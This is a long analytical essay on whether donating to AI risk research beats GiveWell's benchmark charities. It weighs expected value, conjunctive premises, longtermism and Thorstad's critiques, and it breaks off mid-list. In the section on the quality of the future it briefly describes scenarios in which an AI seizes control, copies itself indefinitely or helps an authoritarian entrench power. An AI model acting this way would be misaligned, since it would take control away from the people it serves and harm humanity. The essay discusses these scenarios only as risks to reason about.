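# Whether to Donate to AI Risk Research: The Conditions the Case Must Meet

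## What the donor is deciding and which conditions must hold

AI risk research is technical or policy work meant to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Its funders worry most about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI companies and universities do much of this work, but nonprofits also do some, and many of them ask the public for money. Whether a person who wants to do good should give to these nonprofits is an old question by the field's standards. *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, mentions that readers had already asked several times about the value of donating to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

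Suppose a donor has $10,000 to give at the end of 2026. She can give it to a nonprofit that does AI risk research or to a benchmark charity, which has measured results and a cost per life saved that the research must beat.

The nonprofit will spend most of the money on salaries and computing time. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, which dates from the field's early years, lists what a philanthropist could fund: technical research on making AI systems robust, predictable and aligned with the right goals; research in law, ethics, economics and policy; and education related to such research. These categories still fit the work. Technical staff test AI models for dangerous abilities and try to work out what goes on inside them. Policy staff study what rules might help, and training programmes bring in new researchers, but none of this work produces a count of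 catastrophes averted.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, gives the estimated average cost per life saved for money that GiveWell directed to the four benchmark charities in 2022–2024. The last column divides $10,000 by that cost to get lives saved per $10,000.

| Charity | What it provides | Cost per life saved | Lives per $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller Intl | Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 2.9 |
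| Malaria Consortium | Seasonal medicine against malaria | $4,000 | 2.5 |
| New Incentives | Cash for routine childhood vaccination | $4,500 | 2.2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | Insecticide-treated nets | $5,500 | 1.8 |

So the donor can expect to save two or three people, most of them small children. That is based on averages, and the cost per life varies widely. On its podcast, GiveWell estimates that vitamin A supplements cost anywhere from $1,000 to $8,500 per life saved, depending on the place. GiveWell does not take its own estimates literally. Some inputs rest partly on guesswork, such as whether a programme will work as well in the field as it did in the study (GiveWell 2017). GiveWell also reports there that in 2011 it checked someone else's published cost-effectiveness figure, which it had been relying on, and found it wrong by a factor of about 100.

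### Expected value, the marginal donation and the counterfactual

Nobody can measure the cost per life saved by AI risk research, because a catastrophe that never happens leaves nothing to measure. The donor has to compare the options by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that $10,000 of research lowered the probability of human extinction by one in a billion. About 8 billion people are alive, so the gift would save eight lives in expectation, compared with two or three for the benchmark, but it would almost certainly save nobody. Donating nets is also a gamble, though a much smaller one. Most children who sleep under a donated net would have survived without it, and the cost per life is an average over many nets.

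On both sides the donor should ask what the marginal donation would do, meaning one more gift on top of what the organisation would already receive. In 2026, for example, GiveWell made its largest grant ever, $276 million, to pay for the Against Malaria Foundation's nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, a post from August 2026, says the foundation can still use another $10,000, because the grant covers one country for three years and mainly affects when the foundation spends a small donor's money. If an AI nonprofit has a good candidate but no money for a salary, the marginal $10,000 pays for some weeks of research. If it has money in the bank but cannot find anyone to hire, the same gift may buy very little for now, however good its past work.

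Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the gift and what would have happened without it. It can be much smaller than what the gift pays for, as the Congo grant shows. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the grant buys 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits it with adding only about 46 million. GiveWell expects that without the grant, the Global Fund, the largest funder of malaria programmes, would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets. With the grant, the Global Fund will spend about the same sum on delivery alone, so some of the new nets replace ones that families would have had anyway. The $276 million grant therefore costs $3 per net bought but $6 per additional net. GiveWell expects it to avert 67,000 deaths, or one for about every $4,100, but also worries that so large a grant could lead other funders to cut their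 commitments, which would raise the cost per death averted.

These estimates are based at least partly on observation. GiveWell explains in *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* that, before making the grant, its researchers compared nearby households on opposite sides of a province border, where only one side had recently received nets. Net campaigns were associated with fewer infections and fewer child deaths. There is no similar comparison for AI risk research.

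The benchmark that AI research has to beat also changes. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion, which it describes as a one-off surge, and it expects other donors to give much more to such programmes in the coming years. If cheap ways of saving lives run short as that money arrives, the benchmark will fall.

### Kruel's nine premises

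The Singularity Institute sought donors who think in these terms. Two technology entrepreneurs offered to match gifts to it until January 2011. In *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, Michael Anissimov addressed readers interested in "optimal philanthropy", which he explained as maximising the expected future benefit to humanity per dollar.

In March 2012 Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, tried to spell out what such a donor would have to believe. Kruel's *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012) has nine numbered premises. Five concern an AI that improves its own design at explosive speed, an event that LessWrong's users called FOOM:

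- P1. Fast, dangerous self-improvement is logically possible.
- P2. It is physically possible.
- P3. It is economically feasible.
- P4. It is the default outcome once someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a human's.
- P5. Humans will develop AGI quickly.

The other four take that danger for granted and turn to the charity:

- P6. The institute can solve "friendly AI", the problem of building an AI whose goals are good for people.
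- P7. The institute does not increase the risk from AI.
- P8. It does not make bad outcomes even worse.
- P9. Supporting it now makes sense.

Kruel gave reasons for doubting each of these conditions. Antimatter bombs are physically possible, for example, but making the half gram needed to match Hiroshima would take 2 billion years, so P2 can hold while P3 fails. Work on friendly AI might make AGI easier to build, or leak to people with worse intentions. A nearly friendly AI could leave people alive in a world worse than extinction. On timing, he cited Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell who published his own critique of the institute later that year. Karnofsky thought that trying to produce knowledge for the distant future is probably wasted effort, since better tools will by then produce it far more easily.

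His treatment of P6 has held up best. A donor can accept a frightening estimate of the risk and still have no reason to give, because the chance of solving the problem also matters. Suppose unfriendly AI has a 60% chance of wiping out humanity and some other danger has a 10% chance. If A is the chance of solving the AI problem and B is the chance of solving the other one, work on AI has an advantage only if 0.6 × A is larger than 0.1 × B, which means A must be more than a sixth of B.

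Kruel then combined the premises in two formulas, where ∧ stands for "and":

P(FOOM) = P(P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3 ∧ P4 ∧ P5)

P(CHARITY) = P(P6 ∧ P7 ∧ P8 ∧ P9)

Kruel put in no numbers. He argued from the form, in which each added condition can only lower the result or leave it unchanged, and concluded that the institute was likely to be a bad choice of charity.

Commenters found real faults in the list. P3 implies P2, and P2 implies P1, so P3 alone would be enough. P4 is unnecessary, since something can happen without being the default. P5 is unnecessary too, since self-improvement could still be explosive if it happened a thousand years from now. The institute might also succeed without solving friendly AI, if it kept anyone else from building a dangerous system. And P9 is the conclusion, so a donor who accepts it needs none of the others. The critic who made most of these points called the case "artificially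 conjunctive".

A friendlier reader wanted P6 to concern how much a donation raises the chance that anyone solves the problem, whether or not the institute's staff do it. The reader also wanted P7 and P8 to require only that the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms, because nearly any serious effort makes some dangers worse. Finally, the reader noticed that the argument needs another premise to show that the institute is the best choice, namely that no other charity offers a higher expected value for the marginal donation.

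Kruel conceded that he had counted some doubts twice. His view was also milder than his formulas suggest. He wrote that if he could allocate all the world's resources, he would give a share to existential risk researchers, including the institute, but that he would choose another cause if he could choose only one. These judgements are compatible, and a donor who can give to only one cause has to make the second.

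### Five conditions for a donor today

With the duplicates out and the missing premise in, the list shrinks to a chain that depends neither on FOOM nor on any one institute. A donor who prefers AI risk research to the benchmark relies on five conditions:

1. A serious risk exists that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe.
2. Research can lower that risk.
3. The gift changes how much good research gets done.
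4. The reduction in risk per dollar beats the alternatives, on a stated view of whose lives count.
5. Acting on numbers this uncertain is reasonable.

Kruel's first five premises describe one route to the risk in condition 1, but people had already suggested other routes in 2012. One commenter described an AI whose self-improvement soon stalls but which gains a decisive lead from a few crucial optimisations, or by running many copies of itself on spare hardware. Condition 2 covers both the institute's chance of success and its chance of doing harm.

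Kruel's formal list has nothing quite like condition 3, although he raised it in the discussion: "Is there enough evidence that my money would make a difference?" An organisation can do excellent work without a given donation enabling it to do more. Condition 4 is the missing premise. Condition 5 addresses Kruel's admitted discomfort that he could find no flaw in the reasoning for enormous stakes, yet could not bring himself to act on it. He compared it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money out of someone by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for.

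People who agree about AI can disagree at any step in this chain. A donor who puts the risk at 20% may give to the Against Malaria Foundation because she thinks richer donors will fund every good AI project anyway, while one who puts it at 1% may give to AI research because she thinks few people work on it and progress is cheap.

### How multiplication misleads in both directions

If all the conditions must hold, the probability that they do is a product, in which each factor assumes that the earlier conditions are true. For three claims:

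P(A ∧ B ∧ C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Five independent steps that are each 80% likely have a 33% chance of all being true, and at 50% each the chance is 3%. Most people overlook this when every step of a story sounds likely. Schwartz and Sober's *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* illustrates a well-known legal puzzle about this with a negligence case in which the plaintiff must prove a breach of duty, causation and damages. If she proves each to a probability of 0.6 and the three are independent, her whole claim has a probability of 0.216, although each part is more likely than not. An appeal for donations can benefit from the same mistake. The reader may agree that AI could be dangerous, that research sounds useful and that the charity needs money, without working out how likely the whole case is.

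The opposite mistake is to split a claim into so many steps that anything would look improbable. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* takes its main example from the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and so about a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets stood at 75%. A low estimate may have been fair in advance, but the later factors were too low, probably because Silver had set them without imagining how different things would look once Trump had passed four stages. Arbital adds that people forget other routes to the same outcome, that they are reluctant to give probabilities near 0 or 1, and that a sceptic who wants a low answer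 is tempted to add stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, advises there against reasoning this way at all.

One of Kruel's commenters, who writes as gwern, had made the point with smaller numbers. If a theory has two parts and nobody may be more than 99% sure of anything, the theory gets at most 98%. If each part is split into three under the same rule, the theory gets at most 94%, though nothing about it has changed. The drop is much larger when the probabilities are lower. Five conditions at 80% each give a total of 33%, but if each is split into three pieces and every piece also gets 80%, the total falls below 4%. Each piece would need about 93% to keep the total at 33%, and many people would hesitate to assign that figure to all fifteen.

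Yudkowsky's advice still goes too far. He had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, an egregious case of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman defended the method. He replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he had wanted cryonics to work, and that businesses routinely use this method to estimate what share of their visitors will buy, with better results than a single overall guess would give. He granted that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps as having really happened. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so any errors must come from the inputs, which a person can check. Kaufman does this by looking for contradictions. For example, anyone who says 50% for a war, 50% for a war with Russia and 50% for a war with China must, to be consistent, think that the two wars would only happen together.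 Similarly, a donor can estimate her conclusion directly and compare it with the product of her steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's much-discussed estimate of the risk from AI is also a product of conditional probabilities and deserves the same check.

Assuming the earlier conditions hold can raise or lower the probability of condition 3. If research lowers the risk, researchers can probably tell good projects from bad ones, which makes an extra gift easier to use well and condition 3 more likely. But if the danger is obvious, governments and very rich donors may already be paying for the research, which makes condition 3 less likely.

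Adding up routes can go wrong just as multiplying steps can. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes how someone can list many separate ways for an event to happen, give each a moderate probability, and end up nearly certain that it will happen. Ten independent routes to disaster at 10% each give a 65% chance of at least one. If the right figure for each route was 2%, the correct total is 18%. This error is easy to make with a long list of ways AI might go wrong, just as the opposite error was easy to make with Kruel's list of premises.

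### Conditions that come in degrees

Multiplying probabilities suits claims that are simply true or false. Kruel's P1 is such a claim, since fast self-improvement either is logically possible or is not. Conditions 1 to 3 are mostly matters of degree: how large the risk is, how much of it research can remove, how much research the gift adds. For these the donor needs a product of quantities:

expected benefit = size of the risk × share of it that a unit of extra research removes × units of research the gift adds × value of what is at stake

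Halving any factor halves the benefit. In the example with one chance in a billion, the gift was worth eight lives. If half of it replaces money that another funder would have given, and that funder does nothing useful with the savings, the gift is worth four lives, still more than it would achieve at any charity in GiveWell's table. If three quarters of it replaces other money, it is worth two, less than it would achieve through vitamin A supplements and about the same as through nets. An estimate of only a "50% chance that research helps" would hide these differences, because it doesn't distinguish research that removes a tenth of the risk from research that removes a thousandth.

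Besides being too harsh on partial success, Kruel's formula is too lenient on harm. Under the formula, if P7 or P8 fails, the institute is a charity not worth supporting, as if the donor had only wasted her money. But if the research speeds up dangerous AI, she has paid to make things worse, so an estimate of the donation's value has to subtract that harm and can fall below zero.

Condition 5 is a different kind of condition, a claim about how to choose. If a donor is only 80% sure that she should act on tiny probabilities, that doesn't make her gift 20% less likely to work, and it is far from clear that she should multiply by 0.8. Condition 4 has a yes-or-no answer once the other numbers are known, but the answer also depends on her values. The eight lives in the example are those of people alive now. If she also counts everyone who might be born later, the same one-in-a-billion chance is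 worth vastly more.

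## The case from the long-term future

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent the lives of everyone who would have come later. Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important reason for acting now, or one of the most important, gives great weight to that later loss. Many longtermists follow the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse, although it would kill only another 1% of humanity, because survivors of the first could rebuild and humanity could go on for a very long time.

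### How the numbers become so large

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined Earth supporting a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each person lives for a hundred years, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, or ten thousand trillion. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom called these figures conservative because they leave out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

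Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, apply the same reasoning to money. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century. They also assume that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would reduce that risk by 1%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000. They treat a small gift as a proportional share of a large one, so $10,000 lowers the probability by one in 10 billion. The table shows this reduction multiplied by their three estimates of the expected number of future people, and by the number of people alive now.

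| Who counts | Number of people | Lives per $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Future people, main estimate | 10²⁴ | 100 trillion |
| Future people, low estimate | 10¹⁸ | 100 million |
| Future people, restricted estimate | 10¹⁴ | 10,000 |
| Only people alive now | 8 billion | 0.8 |

The restricted estimate assumes that ten billion people per century will live on Earth for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, with no chance of a larger future population. Even on these assumptions, the gift does thousands of times more good than giving the same money to a benchmark charity, which would save two or three lives. If only people alive now counted, the gift would do less good than the benchmark on the same inputs.

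The higher estimates of the expected number of future people come from small chances of enormous populations. Greaves and MacAskill cite a figure of 10³⁶ lives for a humanity that fills the Milky Way, so even a 0.01% chance of that outcome makes the expected number at least 10³². A 50% chance that nobody comes after us has much less effect, because it only halves the expected number.

The two inputs about AI are judgements, and Greaves and MacAskill say no hard quantitative evidence exists for them. They meant the 0.1% to be very cautious. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. *Critical review of The Precipice*, an essay that disputes this estimate, reports that about ten percentage points of it come from AI. Replacing the 0.1% with Ord's 10% for AI multiplies every number in the last column by 100.

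### What else has to be true

Besides the five conditions that any donor to AI risk research relies on, this argument depends on four claims: that it is a loss if future people never exist, that their welfare matters no less because they live far in the future, that the future will be good on balance, and that surviving this century makes a long future likely.

Philosophers disagree most about whether it is a loss if future people never exist. On the total view, every additional happy life makes the world better, so an empty future is a vast loss. Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and someone who is never conceived is not worse off. On these views, extinction is terrible for the eight billion people who die, but the absence of later generations adds nothing to the harm. A donor who holds a person-affecting view belongs in the bottom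 row of the table. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial views about this question.

The usual objection to person-affecting views is the non-identity problem. Nearly every large policy changes who meets whom, and so which children are born. If governments wreck the climate and people in 2300 live badly as a result, those people would not have existed under a better policy. On a strict person-affecting view, the outcome is then no worse, which is hard to believe. Some versions avoid this by comparing each person in one future with a counterpart in the other, who need not be the same person. A donor who accepts one of these versions can care how future people fare, and so object to wrecking the climate, without counting their absence after extinction as a loss.

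The argument is also very sensitive to pure time preference, which means giving a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about a 20,000th of a life today, and an endless future with a steady population counts for only as much as about a hundred years without discounting. The gift in the table would then save about one life, however long humanity lasts. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley reject such discounting because the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. Most moral philosophers agree, but economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% endorsed a zero rate.

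Partiality may be a better reason for favouring the present. Parents put their own children first, and perhaps people may likewise put their contemporaries first. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this could justify a discount steep enough to defeat their argument. The discount would have to outweigh a ratio of thousands to one, even on the restricted estimate.

If the future will contain more misery than happiness, preventing extinction does harm, and the larger the future population, the greater the harm. Greaves and MacAskill assume that most lives will be well worth living. So do many people who are alarmed about AI. *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page from the campaign around the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a future that is likely to be wonderful if humanity avoids wiping itself out. Nobody can check this, but moderate doubt does little to weaken the argument.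 Suppose a donor gives a good future a 70% chance and an equally bad one 30%. The expected value is still 40% of what it would be if she were sure of the good one, so a gift worth 10,000 lives becomes one worth 4,000. The doubt defeats the argument only for a donor who thinks the bad future is about as likely as the good one, or more likely.

### Thorstad's result under constant risk

The philosopher David Thorstad grants the other three claims and attacks the idea that surviving now makes long survival likely. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each century brings the same risk of extinction, r. The probability of surviving the next two centuries is (1 − r)², of surviving three (1 − r)³, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

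v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves all later risks unchanged. If humanity gets through this century, it gains the century's value, v, and still has a future worth v(1 − r)/r ahead of it. Together these come to v/r. The probability of getting through rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, so the gain is

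fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving it from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. When risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but humanity will probably not last long afterwards, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life.

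If a gift reduces risk by a fixed amount, it is worth less when the total risk is higher. Greaves and MacAskill's $10,000 gift lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 10 billion whatever the total risk, and each unit of probability is worth v/r. With ten billion lives per century, the gift saves five lives if the risk is 20% and 500 if it is 0.2%. Both figures are far below the 10,000 in the table, and five is only about twice the benchmark.

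The size of the AI risk still matters, because the fraction f is a share of all existential risk and so depends on how much of that risk comes from AI. On Ord's figures, AI accounts for about 60% of the total. If $1 billion removes 1% of the AI risk, it removes 0.6% of all existential risk, which is worth 60 million lives, or 600 for each $10,000. Thorstad's result removes the astronomical multiplier, but it does not by itself make the benchmark charity the better choice. That still depends on how dangerous AI is and how much research helps. Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk may be cost-effective for people alive today.

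Cutting risk is worth more if the value of each century grows, but mainly for people who think the risk is low. In the simple model, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, the same cut is worth 4.5v at a risk of 20% and 49,950v at 0.2%. Cubic growth, which might follow if settlers spread through space in every direction, gives 60.5v at 20%. Even if lasting institutions cut the risk of every future century by 10%, starting from 20%, the gain would be only five ninths of a century's value.

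### The time of perils

The model changes completely if risk is high now and later falls to a very low level, which is the time of perils hypothesis. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the danger lasts N centuries, including this one, with risk r in each, and that the risk is s per century ever after. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

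The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous period, and it never exceeds v. The rest is the extra chance of getting through this century, multiplied by the chance of getting through the remaining dangerous ones and by the value of the safe future. With a 10% cut in a 20% risk, a danger lasting two centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, that comes to 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 9,999v, or about 160 centuries of human life. These are Thorstad's results for the same 10% cut under other assumptions:

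| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The danger has to be short as well as temporary. Thorstad compares someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend to someone with the same chance every day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on staying alive, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die whatever happens today, and might do better to enjoy the time left. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01%, the benefit of the $10,000 gift rises back to about 8,000 lives.

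Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so soon. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be even more powerful. Ord and Sagan hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how wisdom would reduce the risk by a factor of thousands. Even a world government would have a limited effect, because a country with 5% of the world's population would have only twenty times as many people to protect if it united with all the others.

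Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so a society that allocates its resources well will spend more and more on safety. Thorstad considers this economic argument one of the best, but objects that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas pessimists worry about technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids, for example, could send one towards Earth. And countries have an incentive to let each other pay for safety.

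Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at one in 10,000 for the century. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine that a few colonists on Mars could stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth.

*High risk, low reward* sets aside a possibility that many longtermists rely on, which is that AI could end the danger. *Time of perils*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the researcher Carl Shulman with a list of reasons to expect risk to fall. Safely built AI could block dangerous AI, and it could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for as long as civilisation lasts. The same list appears in a reply to Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, which adds that his conclusion requires more than 99% confidence that humanity will never reach such a state.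 The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 90% chance that risk stays at 20% per century, and a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.01% per century. The same 10% cut is then worth about 16 centuries on average, compared with a tenth of a century if the donor were certain that risk is constant.

Another reply given there is that AI is a one-off danger. At some point people build a machine more capable than themselves. If it doesn't destroy them, any later AI that tried to would have to overcome the first, which had a head start. Unlike nuclear war, which could come in any century, AI would then be poorly described by a constant r.

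These averages can mislead because, as one of the forum's commenters noticed, the worlds in which research removes a lot of risk may not be the worlds with a long future. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity is fragile and faces a 40% risk in every century, and a 50% chance that it is secure and faces almost none. The average risk this century is 20% and the average future is enormous, so multiplying the two makes research look extremely valuable. But research can remove much risk only in the fragile world, where the future is short. The donor needs a single scenario in which the danger is real but passes. Safely built AI offers one, so the long-term case is stronger for funding AI research than for funding work on asteroids, but she must also believe that AI will be powerful enough to end nearly every other danger.

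### Three alleged mistakes and the replies

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) says that longtermists, when calculating their figures, confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over all time, ignore other dangers, and assume too large a population.

Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is a bigger change than it sounds, because it applies to the probability that humanity lasts for a billion years. For humanity to have even that small a chance of surviving ten million centuries, the risk per century would have to be about two in a million. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than an estimate of 20%, and it would have to stay that low over periods that nobody alive can influence. A donor can plausibly affect the risk in this century, and perhaps in the next few.

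Thorstad illustrates the effect of other dangers with a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. In one of their models, each year of life saved costs $18 to $50, below Thorstad's benchmark of about $100 for global health. But people saved from a pandemic can still die of something else. If the total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, and to between $35,000 and $100,000 if the programme lowers risk only in this century. However, the risk of biological extinction in the model is at most about one in 7,000 per century, so a donor who thinks AI is far more dangerous would get a much lower cost from the same formula.

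Thorstad points out that longtermists often estimate future population from how many people a planet could support, rather than from how many children people will have, as demographers do. Fertility is falling almost everywhere. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if it settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Greaves and MacAskill's $10,000 would then save two or three lives, the same as the benchmark. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of this calculation and concedes that such long projections could be wrong.

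In May 2025, David Mathers put that question to the forum in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, answers that the corrections are too small to matter. If there is a 10% chance that a nearly riskless state is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity avoids other disasters until it gets there, the value of preventing a catastrophe falls by a factor of 100. If there is a 1% chance that people ever try to create a very large population, the value falls by another factor of 100. Bentham's Bulldog starts from 10⁵² future people, so both reductions together still leave an expected 10⁴⁸.

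Whether this reply works depends on the starting estimate. On the restricted estimate, the gift beats the benchmark by a factor of about 4,000, so dividing its value by 100 twice would put it behind. On the main estimate, its value could be divided by 100 six times and the gift would still be ahead. The reply therefore succeeds only for a donor who takes the very large futures seriously, which usually means futures with space settlement or digital minds.

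Thorstad replies in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that people cannot assign a 1% chance to a scenario just because their argument needs it. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future must listen to endless Christmas songs, and says he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The strong form of the time of perils makes several demanding claims: that risk is very high now, that it will fall rapidly by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years. He wants positive evidence for each claim, and warns that if longtermists repeatedly fall back on small probabilities, these will eventually offset even the enormous numbers in their calculations.

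The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises there, replies that a hypothesis can be unproven, or even probably false, without having a negligible probability. He is right about the logic. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01%. That scenario alone adds 80 lives to the value of her gift, many times the benchmark. If she gives the scenario a 0.01% chance instead, it adds less than one life. So she needs some reason for the probability she chooses. The carols are not a fair comparison because, as Mathers points out, people generally want humanity to survive and will work towards it, whereas hardly anybody wants the carols. That makes a fall in risk more plausible, though it is weaker support for the risk staying low for a million years. Whether a donor should act on such chances at all is a separate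 dispute.

### Survival and the quality of the future

80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* takes the traditional view that survival comes first, because a civilisation that continues can solve its other problems later. Some longtermists now put more weight on how good the future will be. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving but, if it does, will achieve only 30% of the value it could have had. The expected value is then 27% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise that to 30%, while achieving the full value at the same 90% chance of survival would raise it to 90%. On these numbers, improving the quality of the future could gain 21 times as much as ensuring survival, but they don't show how much of that gain anyone can bring about.

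AI is central to this shift because it could determine early on what the long-term future is like. In one scenario Greaves and MacAskill describe, an AI takes control and builds a large civilisation of its own. In another, an authoritarian leader uses AI to crush opposition, then hands power to an AI with the same goals. An AI could copy itself indefinitely and would not age, so either regime might last as long as civilisation does.

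In both cases a great many beings exist whatever the donor does, and she affects how well they live. She therefore doesn't have to believe that an empty future would be a loss. She also doesn't have to believe that the future is good on balance, since making a bad future less bad is worthwhile too. This makes the argument for AI research acceptable on many more views of population ethics than the argument from extinction. It is still hard to accept on the strictest person-affecting views, because the better future would contain different people. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen uses this non-identity problem to question whether people have a duty to put such improvements first, even if the result would be better.

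For a donor, the change affects both the value of success and the choice of nonprofit. If an AI that seized control would create a civilisation half as good as a human one, preventing the takeover is worth half as much as preventing extinction. If the AI would fill the future with suffering, preventing the takeover is worth more than preventing extinction. Research that makes AI obey its operators reduces the danger of a takeover but could also help a dictator. A donor who worries about that has reason to support policy work on who controls advanced AI as well as technical research, both of which Greaves and MacAskill recommend.

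Thorstad's arithmetic also applies to efforts to improve the quality of the future. The value of an improvement is limited by how long it lasts, and at a constant risk of 20% per century, the civilisation it improves would last about four more centuries on average. The improvement also has to survive changes of government and technology. If a rule for AI companies lapses after twenty years, it may still have been worth paying for, but most of its value has to come from what happened in those twenty years.

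## The case from people alive today

If AI wiped out humanity, it would kill about 8.2 billion people alive today. Some advocates of work on AI risk think those deaths are reason enough to fund such work, whatever anyone believes about future generations. They mostly address governments. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that the methods governments already use to judge road safety and pollution rules justify spending far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters.

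### Why the longtermist argument proves too much

Shulman and Thornley object to using the longtermist argument to guide governments, for two reasons. Many voters reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. And anyone who accepts the premise has to accept much more than a bigger safety budget, because almost any sacrifice today would be worth making for even a minuscule cut in the risk.

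They give examples of what a government might then do. It could pay scientists large salaries to stay out of fields that are only slightly dangerous. It could build underground colonies, permanently cut off from the rest of the world, where residents train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care, parks and the arts. A democratic government that tried this would lose most of its support.

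This objection has less force against a donor. She spends her own money, so she doesn't need her fellow citizens to accept the premise. But if she doubts it herself, or thinks an argument with such consequences must contain a mistake, she needs a case based only on the interests of people alive now.

### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley mostly rely on Ord for the size of the risk. His estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, which Shulman and Thornley define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade, and an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years. That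 is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a package of measures for the US government, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The test has four steps:

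1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
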